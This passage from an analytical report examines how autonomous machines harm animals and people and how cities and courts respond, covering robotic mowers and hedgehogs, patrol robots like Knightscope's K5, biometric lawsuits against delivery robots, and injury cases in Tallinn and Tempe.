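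The curved path caused more acute stress, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The platform could not drive a smooth arc, so it stopped, turned and moved off again several times. The researchers think this made its movement hard for the dog to interpret. She calmed down quickly on the straight passes, accepting a treat about 30 seconds after the first, 12 seconds after the second and almost immediately after the third.

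The study tested one dog, at home, with a robot 25 centimetres long that moved at about a fifth of the speed of a typical delivery robot. The dog lived with one of the researchers, and whoever recorded her behaviour could see which path the robot was taking. The result can't show that curved paths are bad for dogs, but it gives reason to question stopping as the standard safe response, because a delivery robot that halts, turns and restarts in a crowd moves much as the study's robot did. An operator could test this cheaply with its own robots and a few dozen dogs of different temperaments.

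### Mowers and dead hedgehogs

The best-measured case of autonomous machines injuring animals is robotic lawn mowers injuring hedgehogs in gardens. The mowers are quiet, so people often run them at night, when hedgehogs look for food. Hedgehogs roll up when threatened instead of running away.

Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 robotic mowers on dead hedgehogs. They used carcasses from four weight classes, placed them in three positions and graded the damage from 0 to 4. Some models could injure or even kill a hedgehog, and others did little or no harm. None could detect a hedgehog in time to avoid touching it, and young animals were a particular problem.

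A later study by the same group, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, had similar results. All but one of the mowers had to touch the carcass to detect it. Taller hedgehogs were less likely to suffer damage. Whether a carcass was frozen or thawed made no difference, which matters for the method because a frozen body is much firmer than a living animal.

None of the technical features compared in the later study changed the probability of injury. Buyers therefore can't tell from a specification sheet which mower is safe, so someone has to test each model. The researchers designed a standard test that uses hedgehog crash-test dummies. Dummies should make results easier to repeat, because carcasses vary.

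The researchers recommend 50 trials per model, because the uncertainty about a model's injury risk kept shrinking up to that number. If a mower injures no dummy in 12 trials, one for each combination of weight and position in the 2021 study, its true injury rate could still be as high as about 22%, using a 95% limit. After 50 trials without an injury, the limit falls to about 6%. By the same reasoning, a demonstration in which a delivery robot stops for one dog is very little evidence that it will reliably stop for dogs.

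The tests measured what happens when a mower meets a hedgehog. The 2021 study could not estimate how often they meet or how a live hedgehog would respond. According to *Facing Danger*, which examined hedgehogs' reactions to robotic mowers, many hedgehogs will likely encounter several mowers in their lifetime.

### Counting injured hedgehogs

Anne Berger of the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin collected cases of hedgehogs with cut injuries across Germany. The institute reported 370 cases between June 2022 and September 2023, and 47% of the animals (about 174) died, according to *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen*, a motion by the Greens in the German parliament (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026).

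These cases show that serious cuts are not freak accidents, but they do not establish how many hedgehogs mowers injure. Many wounded animals crawl into bushes and die unseen, so the count is too low. But garden tools, netting and predators also injure hedgehogs, so a cut does not prove that a robot was responsible.

The motion also cites about 400 injured and up to 40 dead hedgehogs in Leipzig in 2024. That figure for injured animals is higher than the institute's count for the whole country over 16 months, and the share that died is far lower. This is most likely because the two counts differ in what they include and how thoroughly people searched, so adding them together would be a mistake.

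The effect of mowers on the hedgehog population is even harder to determine. Counts of road-killed hedgehogs in south-eastern Bavaria fell by about 80% over nearly 40 years, a decline that began long before robotic mowers became common. The usual explanations are lost habitat, traffic and a shortage of insects. But a new cause of death can still harm a shrinking population, and a hedgehog that dies slowly from cuts suffers regardless of the effect on its species.

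### Night bans in German cities

On October 1, 2024, Cologne banned robotic mowers from running between half an hour before sunset and half an hour after sunrise. *Schutz von Igeln und weiteren Kleintieren* (Mentz, 2024) includes the full order, attached to a motion asking Lübeck to copy it. Cologne relied on the Federal Nature Conservation Act, which forbids injuring or killing specially protected animals, including hedgehogs, and lets local authorities take the measures needed to enforce this. Owners can apply for an exemption if they show that their mower endangers no small animals, for instance on a roof lawn. A court challenge would not have stopped the order from taking effect, but the order names no fine.

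Other places followed with their own versions:

- Stadt Erlangen's *Allgemeinverfügung*, the city's general order, bans mowing robots from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m. all year. It also restricts the use of trimmers and mowers near shrubs and trees unless someone has first checked for hedgehogs.
- Schwerin's ban runs from an hour before sunset to an hour after sunrise, and Landeshauptstadt Schwerin, the city authority, exempts green roofs without an application.
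- Ansbach appears to exempt mowers that can steer around animals at a safe distance. Stadt Ansbach requires the owner to notify it first and send data sheets and photographs.
- Augsburg's order of August 2026 carries a fine of up to €50,000, according to Stadt Augsburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern* (2026).

ntv reported in *Schutz für Igel* (2026) that the district of Kassel adopted a night ban in July 2026 and was not the first in the state of Hesse to do so. Stadt Freiburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern in Freiburg* (2026), which bans running robot mowers at night, has the same legal basis as Cologne's order.

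Erlangen's fixed hours are the easiest to check, since a neighbour needs only a clock. But the sun sets there before 7 p.m. in October, so the ban starts too late for part of the autumn. Ansbach's exemption is the most relevant to other kinds of robot because it rewards a safer design. However, it relies on the manufacturer's data sheet, and the Danish-led experiments give good reason not to trust that without a standard test.

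Munich refused to ban robot mowers at night. In *Umsetzung eines nächtlichen Fahrverbots für Mähroboter* (2025), the city's climate and environment department (Referat für Klima- und Umweltschutz) accepts that mowers kill hedgehogs. But it argues that the law requires a specific danger for a ban, which the city could not quantify because nobody knew how many local hedgehogs mowers had injured. The department doubts that anyone could find out, since wounded animals hide and owners rarely report their own machines.

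That may be legally sound, but it is a poor safety rule. An authority that needs local injury figures before it can act may never be able to act if nobody has to supply them.

Munich had another reason not to impose a ban, because its noise rules already prohibit running private robotic mowers between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., though the department admitted that it could hardly check compliance. These rules might explain why the Greens' motion lists Munich among the cities with a ban, a year after its council had decided against one.

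### Whether the bans work

There is no good evidence yet that the bans have reduced injuries. When Karlsruhe asked Cologne about its ban, Cologne knew of no reported violations, according to Stadt Karlsruhe's *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (2026). Owners may all be obeying the ban, but it is at least as likely that nobody is checking gardens at night. Karlsruhe decided against a ban, partly because it lacked staff, and said it had received no reports of hedgehogs hurt by mowers.

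Because the bans start on different dates, wildlife rescue centres could test their effect. The centres could record every hedgehog that arrives with cuts, then compare the numbers before and after each ban with those from cities that have none. They would have to allow for rising mower sales. Germans bought 110,000 of the machines between January and April 2025, 45% more than in the same months of 2024.

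The Greens wanted to avoid the enforcement problem altogether. Their motion of May 2026 would have required manufacturers to block new mowers from running at night from 2027 and to send a free software update to suitable older ones, with exceptions for sports clubs. They also called for a certified hedgehog test by 2030. Mowers should be able to pass such a test, since recent tests of new models show progress, especially in those that combine cameras with lasers.

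In June the parliament's environment committee recommended rejecting the motion. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2026), the Christian Democrats objected to more bureaucracy and pointed out that cars kill far more hedgehogs without anyone banning driving. The Social Democrats thought it was not a federal matter. The comparison with cars is weak because people need to travel at night, while mowing can wait until morning. The objection to bureaucracy is stronger against local bans than against a software lock, which needs no inspectors in gardens. In a similar debate in Switzerland, the government of the canton of Bern opposed a night ban in November 2026 and preferred public information, though the cantonal parliament has the final say, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026).

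### Why a sidewalk is different

The mower findings do not apply directly to delivery robots. A mower has blades close to the ground and covers the whole lawn, where hedgehogs feed. Munich's environment department notes that hedgehogs use roads mainly to travel between shelter and food. A delivery robot has no blades and passes through in a line, so it has fewer chances to hit a hedgehog and would injure it differently if it did. Its wheels might still hurt a small animal curled up in front of it.

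Cologne's order describes parks and cemeteries as substitute habitats for hedgehogs that can no longer live in the countryside. A patrol robot on a park path at night could meet many of the same animals as a mower, though it has no blades. A park authority could reasonably ask for a test with hedgehog dummies before allowing such a robot.

A night restriction would be far easier to enforce on delivery robots than Cologne's ban is on mowers, because a single operator can change the hours of every delivery robot in a city, while thousands of households set their own mowers' timers. There is no evidence so far that sidewalk wildlife needs such a restriction.

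### The cat in San Francisco

On October 27, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi killed KitKat, a well-known cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Security camera footage later showed a woman crouching beside the stopped car and trying to coax the cat out before the car drove off. A human driver would probably have seen her and waited.

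In an earlier crash, a Waymo car killed a small dog that its system had detected. Neither the car nor its safety driver braked, and the company said the dog's path had made it hard to avoid. Better detection alone would not have saved the dog, though it might have saved the cat.

The federal crash-reporting order for automated cars focuses on injuries to people and damage to property. The law generally treats a pet as property, and since 2025 companies have not had to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 in damage. The death of a shop cat like KitKat could easily fall below that threshold. The public learned of KitKat's death from witnesses and cameras.

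Jackie Fielder, who represented the district on the Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution urging California to let voters in each county decide whether driverless cars may operate there. State agencies license the cars, so the city could not ban them itself. Her proposal would not have made companies record the animals they hit. A city that issues permits for sidewalk robots could collect this information about them by adding injured animals to its incident form.

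## Patrol robots and cameras that record passers-by

A fixed security camera filmed the woman who tried to coax KitKat out from under the taxi. Patrol robots carry similar cameras around, and the best documented of these robots is Knightscope's K5. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, an investigation published with the nonprofit outlet Proof News, found evidence of at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had won the most contracts and accounted for most of the cancellations.

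The count probably leans towards robots that made the news, since reporters are far more likely to cover the end of a contract in a subway station than a warehouse contract that runs for years. The cancellations are therefore better evidence about robots in public places than about the whole business. Knightscope's *Investor Relations* page lists 434 clients in 42 US states, but the company also sells software and human guards, so many of those clients may never have had a robot.

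### What a K5 records

The K5s that patrolled a Silicon Valley mall in 2016 had nearly 30 sensors and laser rangefinders and could sense their surroundings out to more than 300 feet (90 metres), according to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016). Knightscope designed them to alert the authorities to abnormal events and known criminals.

Passers-by can see that the robot has cameras, but few would guess that it may also detect their phones. In 2019 the city council of Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, saw a presentation on the K5's functions, which included face recognition, number plate recognition and scanning for wireless devices. This scanning can track people even if the robot cannot identify their faces. Users could also flag someone with a label such as "sketchy dude" or "causes trouble", according to MuckRock's *This week's FOIA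 Round-up*. The sales presentation does not show that the police switched on all of these functions, but a person given such a label would have no obvious way to discover or contest it.

Who controls the recordings depends on the contract. In Huntington Park they went to Knightscope, and the police had no access to them, according to autoevolution's *HP RoboCop Shows How Far We Still Have to Go*. In New York, the mayor said the city would not let the company own the video, and officials promised that the robot would not record sound or use face recognition. Both cities leased the same model, the K5, so people could not tell by looking at one what it was collecting or for whom.

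### The toddler at the Stanford mall

On July 8, 2016, a K5 patrol robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, his mother said the robot ran over his right foot, which swelled but was not broken. She also said a security guard had told her the same robot had hurt another child a few days earlier.

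Knightscope apologised for what it called a freak accident, but disputed that the robot had knocked the boy down. According to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said its video showed him running towards the robot, which veered away and stopped, before he looked back at his parents, ran into it and fell. If both accounts are right, the robot must have started moving again and rolled over his foot while he was on the ground beside it. A machine this heavy should stay still after a contact until a person has checked that nobody is in the way.

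The mall took both of its robots off patrol. It had been renting them for $6.50 an hour, about a quarter of what a human patrol might cost, according to Fast Company's *A Robot Security Guard Allegedly Attacked Toddler In A Mall* (2016). The mall did not answer when Proof News later asked whether the contract was still active.

### The San Francisco animal shelter

Thomasen's example of a robot that kept people away came from the San Francisco SPCA, a charity that runs an animal shelter. In late 2017 the charity rented a K5, named it K9 and had it patrol the sidewalks around its buildings. Krista Maloney, a spokeswoman, said that tents had sometimes made those sidewalks unsafe for staff. She said there were fewer tents and car break-ins after a month with the robot, according to Business Insider's *Robots are being used to deter homeless people*. Knightscope called such reports sensationalised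 and denied that the charity had hired the robot to keep homeless people away, according to Quartz's *Robots are being used to shoo away homeless people in San Francisco*.

One month of staff impressions is weak evidence that crime fell, because break-ins vary from month to month. The effect on the tents is more believable, but the people in them may only have moved a short distance. KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism* reported that one tent was left, across the street, where the robot did not go. A homeless man named Kevin told the station that the robot made an irritating noise and that his dog barked at it constantly for about a week before getting used to it.

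A pedestrian named Taylor started the process that took the charity's robot, K9, off the sidewalk. She had been campaigning for limits on delivery robots when K9 stopped about ten feet from her, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. She wrote to the charity that day and copied the mayor and members of the Board of Supervisors. On December 1 the Department of Public Works objected to the robot, and the charity faced a fine of up to $1,000 a day if it kept using the sidewalk without a permit. The supervisors were about to pass an ordinance that covered only robots that carry goods, but the city could still act because K9 was on the public right-of-way.

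The charity gave up the robot in mid-December. According to *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017), it said it had received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism. People had also reportedly knocked the robot over, thrown a tarp on it and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. Public anger, on top of the threatened fine, ended the deployment, and nobody ever tested the claim about break-ins.

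### Huntington Park's emergency button

Huntington Park's K5 patrol robot, called HP RoboCop, had the word "POLICE" on its body and an emergency button on its front. In 2019 a fight broke out in a car park at one of the city's parks, and Cogo Guebara pressed the button several times. The robot told her to get out of the way and continued along its route, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean. Someone had to phone 911. Fifteen minutes later a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head, according to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call for Help When Needed*.

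According to Business Insider, the police chief, Cosme Lozano, said that the department was still testing the robot and that its button called Knightscope's headquarters, not 911. The department had not mentioned this when it introduced the robot to the public. A bystander who sees "POLICE" beside an emergency button will reasonably expect it to reach the police, so this button was worse than none. The department could have covered the button until it connected to the police.

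The city paid $60,000 to $70,000 a year for a robot that was in effect a moving camera, and its own officers could not watch the footage. If the robot ran day and night, it cost about $7 or $8 an hour. A private guard, who unlike the robot could call an ambulance, costs roughly $19 an hour in wages, based on the American average of about $40,000 a year.

### The New York subway trial

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, emphasized the K5's low price when he introduced one at the Times Square subway station on September 22, 2023. The lease cost $9 an hour, and he pointed out that this was below the minimum wage and that the robot took "no bathroom breaks, no meal breaks". It would work from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months, in the main station area but not on the platforms. *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023) also records a promise to assess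 the robot's effectiveness at the end of the trial.

The NYPD's subway robot had four cameras and a top speed of 3 miles per hour, and it could not climb stairs, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. Two police officers had to accompany it at all times to protect it, Sommerfeldt reported in *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*. At the launch, officials had said one officer would accompany it, mainly to answer riders' questions.

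These escorts make the $9 figure misleading. The police department spent $12,250 on the lease, according to Fox News' *‘Kind of scary’*. At six hours a night from early October to early December, the robot patrolled for about 370 hours, so the lease cost around $33 an hour. Two officers, each on an average American police salary of roughly $80,000, would add about $77 an hour. Adams said the officers would leave after the trial, which might have made the robot cheap, but it never patrolled alone.

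After the two months, the robot sat in a storage room in the station, visible to passers-by through the window. The city had paid for several more months and said it was considering another location, but in early 2024 the police announced that the trial was complete. City leaders did not tell Proof News why they had not renewed the trial.

The city has not shown that the robot reduced crime. One machine working six hours a night in one station could hardly have had a measurable effect, and subway crime had already fallen 4.5% that year before it arrived. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the city's Department of Investigation to examine whether the police had broken the POST Act. That law requires a public comment period before the police deploy new surveillance technology. During such a period, people could have asked what the robot was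 supposed to achieve and how the city would measure its success.

In 2021, New York City's police returned a leased robot dog made by Boston Dynamics after a public outcry. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who represents part of the city in Congress, had objected that the police were testing such machines on low-income communities of colour.

### Singapore, Ohio and Oregon

Singapore gave its patrol robots a broader task than the K5 had in New York. In September 2021, two robots named Xavier began a three-week trial in Toa Payoh Central, a busy town centre. Their software checked for people smoking where it was banned, selling goods illegally, riding motorised devices on footpaths or gathering in groups larger than the pandemic rules allowed. When it detected any of these, the robot alerted a control centre and could display a message to the people involved. The software assessed everyone in view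 for behaviour that would seldom justify an investigation, whereas a camera that records for later use affects few passers-by directly, because nobody looks at most of the footage.

Dublin, a city outside Columbus, Ohio, planned a two-year police pilot of a K5 robot called DubBot in a downtown park, but ended it in May 2026 after less than ten months. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. A city spokeswoman told Proof News that it "did not fully meet our operational needs".

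Knightscope could fairly reply that a robot that deters crime will have few crimes to record. Arrests cannot measure deterrence, so Dublin would have needed to compare reported crimes in the park with those in similar places. A single park is probably too small even for that. If it normally had 10 reported crimes in ten months, the count could easily range from 4 to 17 by chance. A robot that halved crime would lower the expected count to 5, which is within that range. To get evidence, a city would have to run several robots for longer, each in a place chosen at random from a list of suitable ones.

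In Salem, Oregon, three robots from the Oregon company Daxbot patrolled a downtown parking garage for three months to deter trespassers. They recorded number plates, photographed cars that broke the garage's rules and shared data with the police. The pilot ended in April 2026 because funding ran out. Complaints about the garage have since been "drastically down", but the city also had traffic-calming devices there, and a police sergeant said he could not tell which had made the difference.

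In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot on a private campus ordered a man named Adam Pioth to leave. A human guard could have asked him what he was doing there. Pioth filmed himself outwitting the robot, and the clip appeared on a national television show. He kept visiting and noticed that the robots stopped shouting at him and later disappeared.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, calls patrol robots "security theater". No deployment described here has produced good evidence that it reduced crime, though his label may be too harsh for a parking garage at night, where a visible camera could plausibly deter some thieves. Knightscope has moved towards combining robots with people. It bought a security guard firm in 2026, and its chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that technology "cannot do everything — and neither can people".

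### The Illinois lawsuits

Delivery robots record people too. On October 9, 2026, two Chicago men filed proposed class actions against Coco and Serve in the Circuit Court of Cook County (Heather, *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*, 2026). Neither had chosen to have a robot deliver his order. The first, Mitchell Breidinger, ordered groceries through DoorDash in September 2025, and a Coco robot brought them. According to his complaint, he had to stand about a metre from its cameras and lidar sensor while he entered a PIN and a remote pilot watched the live video (Tech Times UK, *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands*, 2026). The second, Barry Schain, received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, most recently five days before he sued.

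Both complaints allege that the sensors captured three-dimensional measurements of the men's faces and hands, and that the companies stored data that could be linked to names, addresses and orders. Breidinger alleges that Coco shares robot data with OpenAI to train AI, and Schain alleges that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies for the same purpose. Serve's filings confirm that it licenses such data, but nobody has proven that the data includes anyone's face geometry.

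The men are suing under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a biometric identifier, such as a scan of face or hand geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. It must also obtain a written release, according to Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026), which was filed in a case about voiceprints. The legislature passed the act because people cannot replace a face or a voice, as they could a password, after someone misuses the data. The act also bars companies from selling, leasing or otherwise profiting from biometric data, even with the person's consent. So if Serve's lidar data counts as biometric, consent alone would not make it lawful to license.

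A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once from a company that scans them repeatedly by the same method, so Schain could probably recover no more for three deliveries than for one. A company faces serious damages only if a court lets thousands of customers sue together.

Coco called the case frivolous and told Oberoi that it had "not collected biometric data in Chicago" and so could not have shared any. Serve said it does not use its data to identify people and did not design its systems to create biometric profiles. Unlike Coco's denial, Serve's statement is mostly about what it does with the data it has.

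Courts have disagreed about whether a defence like Serve's works. According to the law firm Troutman, a federal judge in Illinois held in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation* that plaintiffs need not claim that a company used their data for identification. In 2024 a federal appeals court on the West Coast held in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the law covers face data only if it could identify someone. Neither decision binds the court in Cook County. The act also excludes ordinary photographs, so the plaintiffs will probably need to show that the robots measured a face rather than just filmed one. A lidar scan made to avoid a collision may be too coarse for that, so it would help if the court established the scan's resolution at one metre early in the case.

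### What the lawsuits could mean for bystanders

The complaints also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people on the sidewalk, but both plaintiffs are customers. A customer can sue more easily because an order record shows which company's robot he met, where and when. Mollen's identification problem favours the company here, since a pedestrian would first have to find out which robot had passed and then prove that it had scanned her.

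A victory for the customers might still help bystanders. If the court decided that the robots' scans of customers are biometric, the same scans of pedestrians would presumably be biometric too. A company can get a release from customers fairly easily, since the act now accepts electronic signatures and the app could ask for one before a robot sets off, but it cannot get one from everybody on a sidewalk. The only practical way to comply would be to stop collecting the measurements or make the scans too coarse to describe a face. Otherwise, if 10,000 bystanders each proved a negligent violation, the company would owe them $10 million.

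Operators could instead settle with customers, add a consent box to the app and keep recording everyone else as they do now.

Other cases suggest the law can protect people who never dealt with the company they are suing. The ACLU (2020) sued Clearview AI, which had made faceprints of people in Illinois without their knowledge. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a complaint against Fireflies.AI by a woman whose voice it recorded in a meeting. The complaint also covers participants who did not know the tool was there. Both cases give only limited support to bystanders recorded by robots. Clearview made its faceprints to identify people, which both robot companies deny doing.

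Coco's most specific assurance also does little to protect bystanders. The company said that the data it shares is for navigation and does not come from the beginning or end of a trip, according to 94.7 WDSD's *Delivery Robots Allegedly Scan Customers And Collect Biometric Data, Lawsuits Claim* (2026). Restaurant staff meet the robot at the beginning of a trip and customers at the end, but pedestrians mostly meet it in between, where Coco does share data. Tech Times UK notes that, according to the complaint, Coco has not specified that it blurs or removes people from its lidar data.

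The Illinois act would offer much less protection against a police patrol robot, because it applies to private companies and exempts public bodies and their contractors. A K5 at a Chicago mall would be covered, but one leased by the police department probably would not be.

### The argument that streets are already filmed

New York officials answered questions about the K5's video by pointing to the cameras already in the subway. Richard Davey, then president of the city's transit agency, joked that the subway had more cameras than a Las Vegas casino. Officials said the rules for those cameras would also apply to the K5 because it was only a "camera system on wheels". Delivery companies could make a similar argument about streets, where doorbell cameras, dashcams and phones already record people.

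A single robot makes little difference to privacy where people are already being recorded. Commuters in Times Square were on video long before the K5 arrived with four more cameras. But this argument weakens the case for buying the robot at least as much as the case against it, because if the existing cameras already recorded everything, the robot could add very little security. Shane Ferro, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, said the police never explained what the robot could do that the station's cameras were not already doing.

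The argument is less convincing for a large fleet. A shop's camera records whoever comes to the shop, and its owner usually doesn't know where they go next, whereas a robot company holds video from all over a city. If each of the nearly 800 robots that Serve operated on an average day in mid-2026 passed 500 people, the company's cameras would record people about 400,000 times a day, and many of them would appear repeatedly in different places. Serve says it does not identify them, and there is no evidence that it does. But Serve, or a company licensing its data, could decide to identify people later without changing anything on the robot.

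KQED reported the same concern about shops in San Francisco. A man named Hepner accepted that one grocery store's policy on face recognition was narrow, but pointed out that new software could let the store use the same cameras on workers or on every shopper. A shop can post a notice on its door so that customers can choose to go elsewhere, but people on a sidewalk can read a notice on a moving robot only after its cameras have recorded them.

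### Police requests and limits on storage

Police can also obtain video that a company keeps. Serve gave the Los Angeles Police Department footage that helped to convict a man in a case over the attempted theft of one of its robots, according to 404 Media's *Student Should Have a Healthy Looking BMI*. Serve was the victim in that case and handed over evidence as any shopkeeper might. But such footage would be just as useful to detectives investigating an unrelated case, or to officers who wanted to know who had attended a protest.

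Starship told a university that its policy prohibits sharing video with law enforcement, except in "limited situations involving the prevention or detection of a crime". Most police requests are about preventing or detecting a crime, so the exception could cover nearly all of them. A firmer policy would require a warrant or court order unless someone is in immediate danger, and would require the company to publish how many requests it receives and grants. A city could require both as a condition of its permit.

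The police cannot obtain recordings that a company has not kept. Starship also told the university that it had features to prevent the incidental recording of identifiable people. In Dallas, Avride told a council committee in 2024 that its robots would record faces and number plates but that the data would be censored, according to KERA News (2024). How much this protects people depends on when the censoring happens. If the robot blurs a face before saving the image, nobody can later recover it. If the company blurs faces only in the copies it shares, it still holds the originals, and the police can ask for those. The Stockholm research robot stored no raw images, which suggests that robots can take some useful measurements without keeping them.

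Hoboken has one of the clearest local limits, barring its sidewalk robots from storing any personal information, according to NJDOT BPRC, which recommends that other communities also adopt clear data rules before robots arrive. Hoboken's survey robots come from the same company whose robots recorded number plates for the police in Salem, so the data they collect evidently depends on the customer's instructions. The rule is easier to follow in a survey, though, because measuring sidewalk cracks doesn't require images of pedestrians' faces, whereas a delivery company would argue that it needs video to investigate accidents.

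Bystanders have reason to want some footage kept, because without the robot's video, someone it injures may have no way to prove what happened. A city could require operators to delete ordinary footage within a few days but preserve everything from the minutes around a collision, a fall or a complaint. The injured person should also get a copy, so that the company is not the only one who can say what the video shows.

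## Injuries in Tallinn and Tempe: who is liable

On October 26, 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a crossing against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia, and up to nine people on a city bus were injured. The bus company said the robot then left the scene. Starship, the robot's operator, responded with data from the robot. In Arizona, a woman is suing Starship, saying one of its robots knocked her down in 2023, and the robot's recordings matter in that case too.

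### The Tallinn collision

The robot was working for Bolt, an Estonian ride and delivery company. At about 6 p.m. on a Monday, it came from Tehnika Street and entered the crossing at Luise Street. Tallinn Transport (TLT), the municipal bus company, said the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot. *Trčila avtobus in dostavni robot*, a Slovenian news report, adds that the impact reportedly threw the robot across the road before it drove off.

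The robot did not touch any of the injured passengers, so its low weight and speed did not protect them. A driver who sees something low move into the road after dark may not have time to tell whether it is a machine, a dog or a child.

Starship blamed the robot's mistake on the lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. Software could plausibly confuse a green light for cars with a red one for pedestrians if they appear side by side. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said there were many lessons to learn but that "exceptional situations do occur" (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Yet Tallinn is always dark at six in the evening in late October, and bright advertisements are common in cities. The combination may have been rare at any one crossing, but a fleet as large as Starship's will keep encountering unusual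 conditions.

Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record. That was sensible, but it protects people only at that junction. The company could use its maps and footage of other crossings to look for signals that line up in the same way.

Tallinn had an earlier collision between a bus and a delivery robot in April 2020. The robot struck the bus's right wheel as the bus was turning in the Mustamäe district, and nobody was hurt.

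### Whether the robot left the scene

*Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, says the robot had left before the police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a TLT official told ERR. Starship replied that data from the robot showed it moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes.

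Both accounts could be true, since several minutes may have passed before any police officer came. Clearing the road was reasonable, but it matters more whether anyone at Starship knew that people on the bus might be hurt, and what that person did next. The command log would record whether a remote supervisor or the software moved the robot. A supervisor would have been watching its video soon after the impact and could have phoned the emergency services. If the software moved it, the company may have learned of the injuries later.

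TLT said that leaving an accident without meeting an involved party's legal obligations may be an offence. Those obligations suit a driver who can get out, help and give a name, which a delivery robot cannot do by itself. Estonia still changed its traffic law in 2017 to allow delivery robots on sidewalks.

In another Tallinn crash, on July 23, a remotely driven taxi belonging to a company called Bliq collided with a car while its operator sat about 15 kilometres away. Estonian law treats a remote operator like this as the driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. This rule works well when a person is steering throughout, but it is much less helpful if Starship's robot was crossing without active supervision, as the company says its robots do, because then nobody was driving in the ordinary sense.

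Andrei Novikov, a TLT board member, said the day after the collision that the police would have to establish what had happened and why the robot drove away. Press reports over the following ten days or so mentioned no finding, fine or charge. The Machine Record's entry cites only news reports, not court or regulatory documents. The AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page lists the collision as Incident 1831, with five reports.

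### The parking attendant in Tempe

Trudy Perez was 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe on September 22, 2023. A Starship robot crossed in front of her near a parking garage entrance. She waited for it to pass and walked behind it. It then reversed, struck her lower leg and knocked her down, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), which drew on court records.

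Accounts differ about what the robot did next. The campus police report, quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*, says that it began to drive away, then "abruptly goes into reverse again and heads toward" her while she was still on the ground. Carey (2026), in *Can You Believe It?*, a column for a workers' compensation website, writes that it ran into her a second time. Wilkins writes that it rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. The first impact is therefore better established than any second one, and the robot's video should show whether a second occurred.

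A responder treated Perez at the scene for a four-inch cut near her left elbow. She later had back pain and trouble walking. Her lawyers say she fractured her spine and has a lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). A Starship employee asked the police for her contact details so he could send her the company's insurance information and promo codes for its delivery service.

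Perez is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator in Maricopa County Superior Court for negligence and strict product liability. She seeks special damages, which cover financial losses such as medical bills and lost wages, and general damages for pain and suffering. She also alleges that Starship was using the campus to test its driving software. Starship responds that her own negligence, pre-existing conditions and a third party caused her injuries, and that she must prove any breach of duty.

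Reporters called the suit new in July 2026 but gave no filing date. Arizona generally allows two years to sue over an injury, so the deadline would have been in September 2025. Perez may well have filed before then, since none of the defences Carey lists is about a missed deadline.

### The cyclist in Jersey City

An Avride robot hit Conor Shannon in a Jersey City bike lane in October 2025. He remembers thinking in mid-air how sturdy the machine was before he lost consciousness. Sarah Ahern, a passer-by, had seen the robot pull into the street in front of him. She told News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) that it blinked its screen eyes and tried to turn and finish its delivery. She blocked it with her leg and took photographs before it left.

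It is unclear whether Shannon has filed a lawsuit. News 12 reported in May 2026 that he was suing Avride and Uber, but Cortright reported in July that Shannon was still planning to sue. Avride declined to comment on what it called an active legal matter. New Jersey normally gives injured people two years to sue, so he would have until October 2027.

Shannon's lawyer, Adam Lederman, said this might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. But Perez's fall happened two years earlier, and 404 Media reported it well before Shannon's collision. Nobody keeps a national record of such injuries, so it is unsurprising that even a specialist could miss it.

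### Proving negligence

Negligence is the usual basis for an injury claim. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her injury and losses.

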